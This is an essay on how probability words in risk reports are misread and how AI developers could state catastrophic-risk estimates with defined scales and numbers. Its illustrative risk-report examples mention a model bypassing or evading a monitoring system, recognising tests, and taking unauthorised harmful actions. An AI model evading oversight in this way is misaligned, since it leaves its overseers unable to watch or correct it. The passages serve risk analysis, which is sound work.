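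People's translations of "possible" into probabilities fell into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%, in the older studies that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses as a benchmark. Speakers also tend to use the word for extreme outcomes. When researchers showed people how often various outcomes had occurred and asked which was "possible", many picked an outcome at the top of the range, which had occurred only 5% to 10% of the time. A forecaster who says it is possible that AI will automate most office work by 2030 might therefore mean an extreme outcome with a 5% chance, while a reader takes her to mean about 50%.

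"Unlikely" can also mislead people in the opposite direction. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes experiments in which people used the word mostly for things that had never happened. For example, they called an exam grade "improbable" when no student had got it, rather than when a few had. If a dangerous failure occurs in 20% of tests, an engineer might call it "unlikely", and a manager could conclude that it doesn't occur.

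Putting a number next to the word only partly solves this. The guidance reports an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues with four versions of the same forecast: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first or alone, people tended to name outcomes at or beyond the very end of the range. With the number alone, they avoided these extremes, but most answers were still below the correct one. With the number followed by the word, answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one.

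According to Bodenberger and Thommes, writers usually prefer words for probabilities, while readers prefer numbers. Vague words help forecasters stay credible after a mistake, which gives people who write risk reports a reason to keep using them. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take a precise number as a sign of expertise, unless they think the precision is unjustified. A forecaster who says "7.3%" could therefore lead a lay reader to overestimate her knowledge.

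### Severe outcomes and stated confidence

The event being described can change how people interpret a probability word. The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people read a higher probability into the same word when the outcome was severe. People's interpretation also depends on how common they think the event is.

Both effects could apply to an AI report. If its authors call a minor data leak and a mass-casualty attack equally "unlikely", one reader may take the word to mean a higher probability for the attack, because it is worse. Another may take it to mean a lower probability for the attack, because data leaks are common and AI has never caused such an attack. The experiments don't show which effect will be stronger for a particular reader.

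Readers also confuse how probable something is with how good the evidence is. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. Intelligence reports often combine a probability word with a level of confidence, as in "likely, with low confidence". Low confidence should lead a reader to accept a wider range of probabilities, but the stated confidence affected the middle of participants' ranges more than the width. Both the analysts and the lay participants made this mistake.

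Anthropic's February verdict on novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", also combines an estimate with a statement of how uncertain it is. The statement of uncertainty was meant to widen the range around the estimate, but an official who reads it as the people in the experiment did might change the estimate itself.

Irwin and Mandel also asked people for their best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant and, after a short interval, for the lowest and highest values each word could have. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay participants contradicted themselves. So even a careful reader of a report may not have one stable number in mind for its main conclusion.

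### Language models as readers and writers

People now ask language models to summarise long reports, which can add another round of interpretation between author and reader. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to translate eleven probability words into numbers, repeating each word ten times per model. They compared the answers with a benchmark that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people.

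The models put the words in the same order as people did, and nearly all agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people, an average difference of about five points per word.

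If a report calls a risk "unlikely" and a journalist asks a model to convert that to a percentage, the model may therefore give a somewhat higher figure than most people would. Petridis and colleagues also expect that readers would underestimate the risk if a model wrote the summary and used "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do.

However, a more direct test of models as writers suggests that their wording would lead readers to overestimate probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for a catastrophic flood. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The phrases they chose tended to be too strong compared with expert and IPCC ranges.

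Most of the models in that study were small, and the best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, showed almost no overall bias. Its phrases differed from the reference values by an average of eight percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 for the other models in the comparison. The two studies don't support a simple correction, such as always assuming a model's "unlikely" means a higher probability than it seems to.

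Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also scored each model on whether it used stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for phrases it never used. They call this calibration, but the score measures the order of the phrases, not whether forecast events happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 when describing how likely an event was but 0.37 when describing how certain the prediction was, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. A model choosing at random among all seven phrases would score about 0.5, so the penalty probably explains much of the low scores. To describe certainty, the models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the correct summary figures didn't help.

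A model that summarises a risk report might therefore report "low risk" correctly but turn both "substantial uncertainty" and near-certainty into the same mild phrase. An official who reads only the summary could not tell a well-supported estimate from a guess.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 60% forecast, but it matters a lot for a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%. The test also used only whole percentages, so it couldn't distinguish 0.1% from 0.4%.

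Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it did not remove the upward shift and sometimes caused new mistakes. In several trials, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the question about "almost certain" to be about how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing, and it once answered 1%.

A model's own probability estimate can also affect how it interprets someone else's. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that models interpret the same word as a higher probability when it describes a statement they rate as true, and that this effect is much larger than in people. Suppose an author writes that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely" and means 1%. If the model summarising the report would put the risk at 10%, its summary may move towards 10%, and the reader will think the figure came from the author. Readers may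 trust the summary too much to check it. Research by Steyvers and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues also describe, found that people overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that longer explanations make them more confident whether or not the answer is right.

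## How a report can fix the meaning of its probabilities

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists tried to keep readers from misreading probabilities long before AI developers published risk reports. Most use a scale that assigns a range of percentages to each phrase, such as "very unlikely". The writer still has to say which event the probability refers to, what period it covers and what evidence it is based on.

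### Sherman Kent's table

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, whose staff had, like him, assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

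In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent describes how he and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to assign numerical odds to phrases that express probability. Their first table gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. For their second table, they started from the numbers and used only five levels.

| Phrase | Probability | Resulting range |
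|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for some probabilities, such as 15%. Still, with it, the board would have noticed the problem in 1951, because a member who put the chance of an attack at 20% and another who put it at 80% could not both have signed a report that called an attack "probable".

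Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, to alert officials that they might need a contingency plan. He wanted analysts to use it without a modifier, and he warned that readers would stop noticing it if analysts also used it for trivial matters. AI developers use "cannot rule out" and "plausible" in a similar way, but a reader can't tell whether the writer had no estimate of the odds or preferred not to give one.

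Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his table gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Synonyms caused another problem, because "likely" and "we believe" both came to mean about 75%. Anyone who took "we believe it likely" literally would have to multiply the two and get about 56%. Kent answered that only "likely" should count.

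Several governments now have official scales much like Kent's, although an introductory note to his essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

### The same phrase on different scales

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The directive requires analysts to choose from seven probability terms, each with a percentage range and one permitted synonym. British agencies have a seven-step scale called the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave climate scientists a different set of seven terms.

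"Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% to a US intelligence analyst and 0% to 10% to a climate scientist. The British scale instead uses "highly unlikely", for about 10% to 20%, while NATO's scale uses that term for less than 10%. A British analyst and a NATO analyst who both write "highly unlikely" therefore mean different probabilities, unless both mean something very close to 10%.

The table shows the narrowest term that each scale offers for the same probability.

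| Probability | Kent | US agencies | Climate panel | UK agencies | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 7% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No term | Highly unlikely |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Remote chance | Highly unlikely |
| 0.5% | No term | No term | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance | Highly unlikely |
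| 0.01% | No term | No term | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance | Highly unlikely |

The scales also differ in whether their terms overlap. The climate panel's "unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so an event with a probability of 0.5% is unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely at once. A US analyst who writes "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, which excludes 0.5%.

An AI developer that uses one of these phrases therefore has to name the scale or give the range. Under UK government standards, analysts who use any probability language from outside the Yardstick should similarly state and explain what it means.

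### Probabilities below 1%

The last two rows of the table matter most for catastrophic risk. None of the five scales has separate terms for 0.5% and 0.01%, though the first is fifty times the second. The scales suit questions such as whether one country will invade another, where an analyst can seldom justify a figure as low as 1%.

Differences between small annual risks become very large over a long period. If the years are independent, an annual risk of 0.01% adds up to about 1% over a century, while an annual risk of 1% adds up to 63%. Both annual risks are "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

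Engineers who deal with rare disasters tend to state probabilities as numbers. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. On the British scale, a reactor with a hundred times that risk would still have only a "remote chance" of core damage in a given year.

A developer could write a scale for this purpose with a step for every factor of ten. The following one is illustrative.

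| Term | Illustrative annual probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely low | Below 0.01% |
| Very low | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% |
| Moderate | 1% to 10% |
| High | Above 10% |

The scale helps readers even if nobody can tell a 0.05% risk of an AI catastrophe from a 0.5% one. Kent's experience with his eleven phrases suggests that this may well be true. A team that can't tell them apart could write "very low to low", and readers would know that its uncertainty spans at least part of both steps. Without the scale, the same team would write "very low", and readers could not tell whether it had considered 0.5%.

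### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

ODNI tells analysts to explain their analytic confidence (how good their evidence is), but to avoid confusion, it forbids them to put a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event. Instead of "An attack is likely, with low confidence", an analyst could write "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source."

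Researchers at the National Intelligence University concluded in 2019 that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies still disagreed about what justified a rating of high, moderate or low. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. In most reports, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

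The researchers also pointed out that the two judgements depend on much the same facts. In their invented example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then that she has low confidence in this. They called the combination nonsensical, because evidence weak enough to warrant low confidence can't justify being almost certain.

Low confidence can have the same effect on a claim of safety. A team that puts a catastrophe at 0.01% is 99.99% sure it won't happen. If the team then says that its evidence is poor, readers should ask how it can be so sure. There might be a good reason, such as that the catastrophe requires several rare events in a row and the poor evidence concerns only one of them. The team should give that reason in the report, because putting "low confidence" in a separate sentence doesn't explain how it can be so sure.

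Climate scientists use confidence differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues rate it from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. "Very low" on their scale describes the support for a finding, and they warn against reading it as a probability. When an AI report calls a risk "very low", it is describing the level of risk instead.

They also advise authors generally to state a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high or very high. When experts poorly understand what determines an outcome, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. A report on AI extinction that followed this guidance strictly would probably contain no probability at all. ODNI, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an analyst following its rules would be expected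 to give a probability and explain how weak its basis is.

For AI risk, the advantage of ODNI's approach is that it tells officials what the assessors believe, while the climate panel's prevents readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. A report can get most of both advantages by giving a probability and replacing the bare confidence level with an account of how far the assessors disagree, what their evidence consists of, and which new evidence would change the figure. The UK government already does something similar. It defines analytical confidence partly by how stable a judgement's foundations are, and also has analysts state what is causing the remaining uncertainty and how they could reduce it.

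### A number beside every word

A scale at the back of a report only helps readers who look it up. Kent gave up the idea of printing his table in every estimate, partly because a full list of synonyms would have made it too complicated. Putting the number next to the word avoids both problems. Ho and colleagues note that this number can be a precise value or a range.

In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using numerical probabilities in selected reports. Analysts gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and their confidence in the sources as a letter from A to C. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that defence officials had complained for years about vague phrases, and that the agency's leaders thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, analysts could too.

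The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and, from July 1976, gave a percentage for every major judgement in one of its report series. It continued to do so for at least another year.

One reader in six answered the survey, and percentages were popular with those who did. The survey did not test whether they understood the percentages. A percentage also doesn't improve the evidence behind a judgement, so readers who trust a judgement more because it has a number attached may be trusting it too much.

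The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and it fears that readers would take "55%" as more precise than it is. Giving a range solves much of this problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that when authors have enough information, a range such as 90–95% is preferable to a term from the scale.

The range given with a probability term should be the writer's own estimate. If a US analyst thinks the probability is between 5% and 10%, writing "very unlikely (5–10%)" gives readers more information than "very unlikely" alone. Copying the official range, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", only saves readers from looking it up.

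Busy analysts may not use a scale at all. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the seven US terms restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. The practitioner also says analysts are "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use the official standards, evidently adding the number because "quite unlikely" was not clear enough by itself.

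### What AI reports have to state

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act (statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. They must base these estimates on model evaluations and scenarios of how harm could occur. Separating probability from severity is an improvement on a single verdict of "low risk".

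The EU's Code of Practice allows estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A semi-quantitative estimate might be a score from 1 to 5 in which each score stands for a range. A company may therefore answer "probability: low, severity: high", but this choice of formats does not ensure that companies mean the same thing by "low".

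STREAM deals with an earlier stage. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes STREAM, to which METR staff contributed, as a standard for the information that companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At the time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. This information helps readers interpret a rate measured in a test. But as METR describes it, STREAM is about the quality of tests, so a company could report its tests perfectly without estimating how likely anyone is to build a weapon.

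That report set out METR's own plan to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole poses "significant near-term risk" of losing control of its systems. METR did not attach a probability to "significant", and its 2026 risk report also gave its main verdict in words.

Some AI safety researchers want to go much further and copy the nuclear industry. US regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were sufficiently improbable. WASH-1400, a 1975 study, made the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that apparently minor faults contributed most to the risk, and faults of that kind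 led to the Three Mile Island accident the same year.

The researchers have built nine such models for cyberattacks that use AI. Each one multiplies the number of attacks a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. They break the probability of success down by step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. For one of the nine scenarios, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete each step using an AI model that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

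Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, and each attack needs three steps with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%. Then 4% of the 200 attempts succeed, and at $2 million each the eight successful attacks cost $16 million. If a new AI model raises the first probability from 50% to 75%, the expected cost rises to $24 million. The real risk models use distributions instead of single numbers, which allows statements such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

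A statement in that form specifies the event, the time window and the severity, and readers can see which assumptions produced it. It may still be inaccurate, because the researchers had not yet checked their models against real incidents. They also treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same, but attackers would probably make more attempts once attacks became more profitable, and victims would probably spend more on security.

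One critic thinks it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage they expect, since they would take such effects into account. The critic also suspects that the method hides disagreement, because experts may agree on each narrow step but reject the model that connects the steps, and so disagree about the total. The researchers reply that experts who answer a broad question often imagine different scenarios, while a narrow question at least gets them to estimate the same thing. They would like to try both and compare the answers, which seems right, because a large gap would show that the model omits something the experts consider important or that the experts misunderstood the broad question.

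| Standard or proposal | Does it require a number? | Does it define the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | No, it requires a term from a list | Yes, with a range for each term |
| UK Yardstick | No, it prefers words | Yes, with a range for each term |
| Climate panel's guidance | No, but it prefers one when the evidence allows | Yes, with a range for each term |
| EU Code | No, a qualitative estimate is enough | It separates probability from severity but leaves the format open |
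| STREAM | Not for the probability of harm | It covers how companies describe their tests |
| Quantitative risk models | Yes | Yes, through the event and assumptions in each model |

### Rewriting "AGI by 2030: 50%"

A forecaster who publishes "AGI by 2030: 50%" could mean several things. "By 2030" may or may not include the year 2030. If she thinks there is an 8% chance that AGI arrives during that year, then a 50% probability by the end of 2030 means a 42% probability by the start. She also hasn't said what counts as AGI, whether she is assuming that governments allow development to continue, or whether the 50% is her own opinion or the result of a simulation.

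Here is a fuller version, in which every figure and date is illustrative:

> As of 1 November 2026, my credence is 50% that AGI will exist by 31 December 2030. By AGI I mean an AI system on public sale that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation better than a typical professional. Three named judges will decide in January 2031 whether one existed. My figure includes a 10% chance that governments halt the training of larger models before then. I would put AGI at 5% if they do and 55% if they don't. A simulation gave 60%, which I lowered because it leaves out delays in building power plants.

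The conditional figures let readers check her arithmetic: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50%. A reader who thinks a halt has a 40% chance rather than 10%, but accepts her conditional figures, can also work out a revised forecast: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 55% = 35%.

ODNI also asks analysts to identify developments that would change their judgement. The forecaster could add that she gives AI systems a 50% chance of reliably completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028, and that she would raise her figure to 70% if they can. To be coherent, she has to lower it to 30% if they can't. These figures are also illustrative.

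Few people will quote the whole paragraph. A usable short version is "50% by the end of 2030, allowing for a possible government halt", with a link to the definition of AGI.

### Rewriting "the risk is very low"

A developer's risk team has more to explain, because the phrase "the risk" specifies neither the event nor the number. The table gives all six parts of a probability statement.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
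|---|---|
| Event | Our model takes actions that nobody authorised, and they cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage |
| Time window | 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 |
| Conditions | We release the model with the safeguards described in this report |
| Whose judgement | The five members of our risk team |
| Information | Our test results up to 15 October 2026 and one outside review |
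| Reading | Credences, with a median of 0.05%, a lowest figure of 0.01% and a highest of 0.4% |

On the illustrative scale above, the team's median is "very low" and its highest figure is "low". The report's summary could read: "We consider this risk very low (median 0.05%, range 0.01% to 0.4%). The evidence is limited because no comparable event has happened and the model may have recognised some of our tests." The estimate and the comment on the evidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires.

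The threshold of 10,000 deaths separates severity from probability, but it excludes anything smaller. If the team is worried about attacks that kill a hundred people, it needs a second figure for those. It would need another for the marginal risk, which is what its model adds to the risk from other developers' systems.

Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend assessing a cause and its effect separately, especially when the consequences are serious. The team might put the probability that the model takes seriously harmful unauthorised action at 1%, and the probability that such action causes a disaster of the stated size at 5%. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives 0.05%. A reader can then see that the low total depends mostly on the first figure and look for the evidence behind it.

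ODNI expects analysts to state how a judgement differs from the previous one and why. The team could write, "In May our median was 0.02%. We raised it after the model bypassed a monitoring system in a test." Readers would then learn of an increase that the label would not show, since 0.02% and 0.05% are both "very low". Both figures are again illustrative.

A report can also state what evidence would change its probabilities. Suppose a team member at 0.05% says she would go to 1% if the model evaded monitoring in real use. To be coherent, she must give that at most a 5% chance, because 5% × 1% is 0.05%. If she thinks it has a 20% chance, then her 0.05% is too low, or she wouldn't go as high as 1%.

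### Why developers may not do this

A team can report a number that is more precise than its knowledge supports. Nobody can justify "0.05%" over "0.06%", so the rewrite gives a range and says whose opinions it covers. Words also have a precision problem, because a verbal scale needs cutoffs. On the US scale, 6% and 19% are both "very unlikely", but 21% is "unlikely". The climate panel tells readers to treat its boundaries as fuzzy, but a writer still has to choose one term.

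A developer also has legal and commercial reasons to prefer a vague phrase. After a disaster, victims' lawyers could cite a published 0.4% as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that wrote "very low but not negligible" would also be admitting some danger, but it would have more room to argue about what it meant. A company that published 0.4% might also look more dangerous than a competitor that wrote "very low" about a more dangerous model. Intelligence analysts mostly write for their own government, so they have less reason to worry about lawsuits and competitors. Even so, Kent thought they were always looking for expressions that would absolve them of responsibility. His advice was "Let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours."

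A rule that applied to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage, though not the legal one. The EU Code could have done this, but a company that follows it can still express probabilities in words while its competitor uses numbers.

Even a careful statement can lose its conditions when somebody quotes it. Kent describes tables of nuclear stockpiles that his office had to produce with hardly any evidence. The analysts feared that the tables would be separated from the warnings in the text, so they printed a red notice across the tables saying not to use them without the full caveats. Such a notice helps when someone tears out or photocopies the page, but not when a journalist copies one number into a headline. A developer's best protection is probably to put the event and the date in the same sentence as the percentage, so that quoting them together is easier than separating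 them.

Finally, people can agree on what a statement means and still disagree about its probability. The sceptical group put the risk from AI at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, though both were answering the same carefully worded question. A team that disagrees in this way may be tempted to negotiate a phrase that everyone can sign. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins. ODNI wants officials to hear about significant differences between agencies. In the illustrative risk report, one team member thinks a disaster is forty times as likely as another does, and readers know this only because the team published its range as well as the words "very low".
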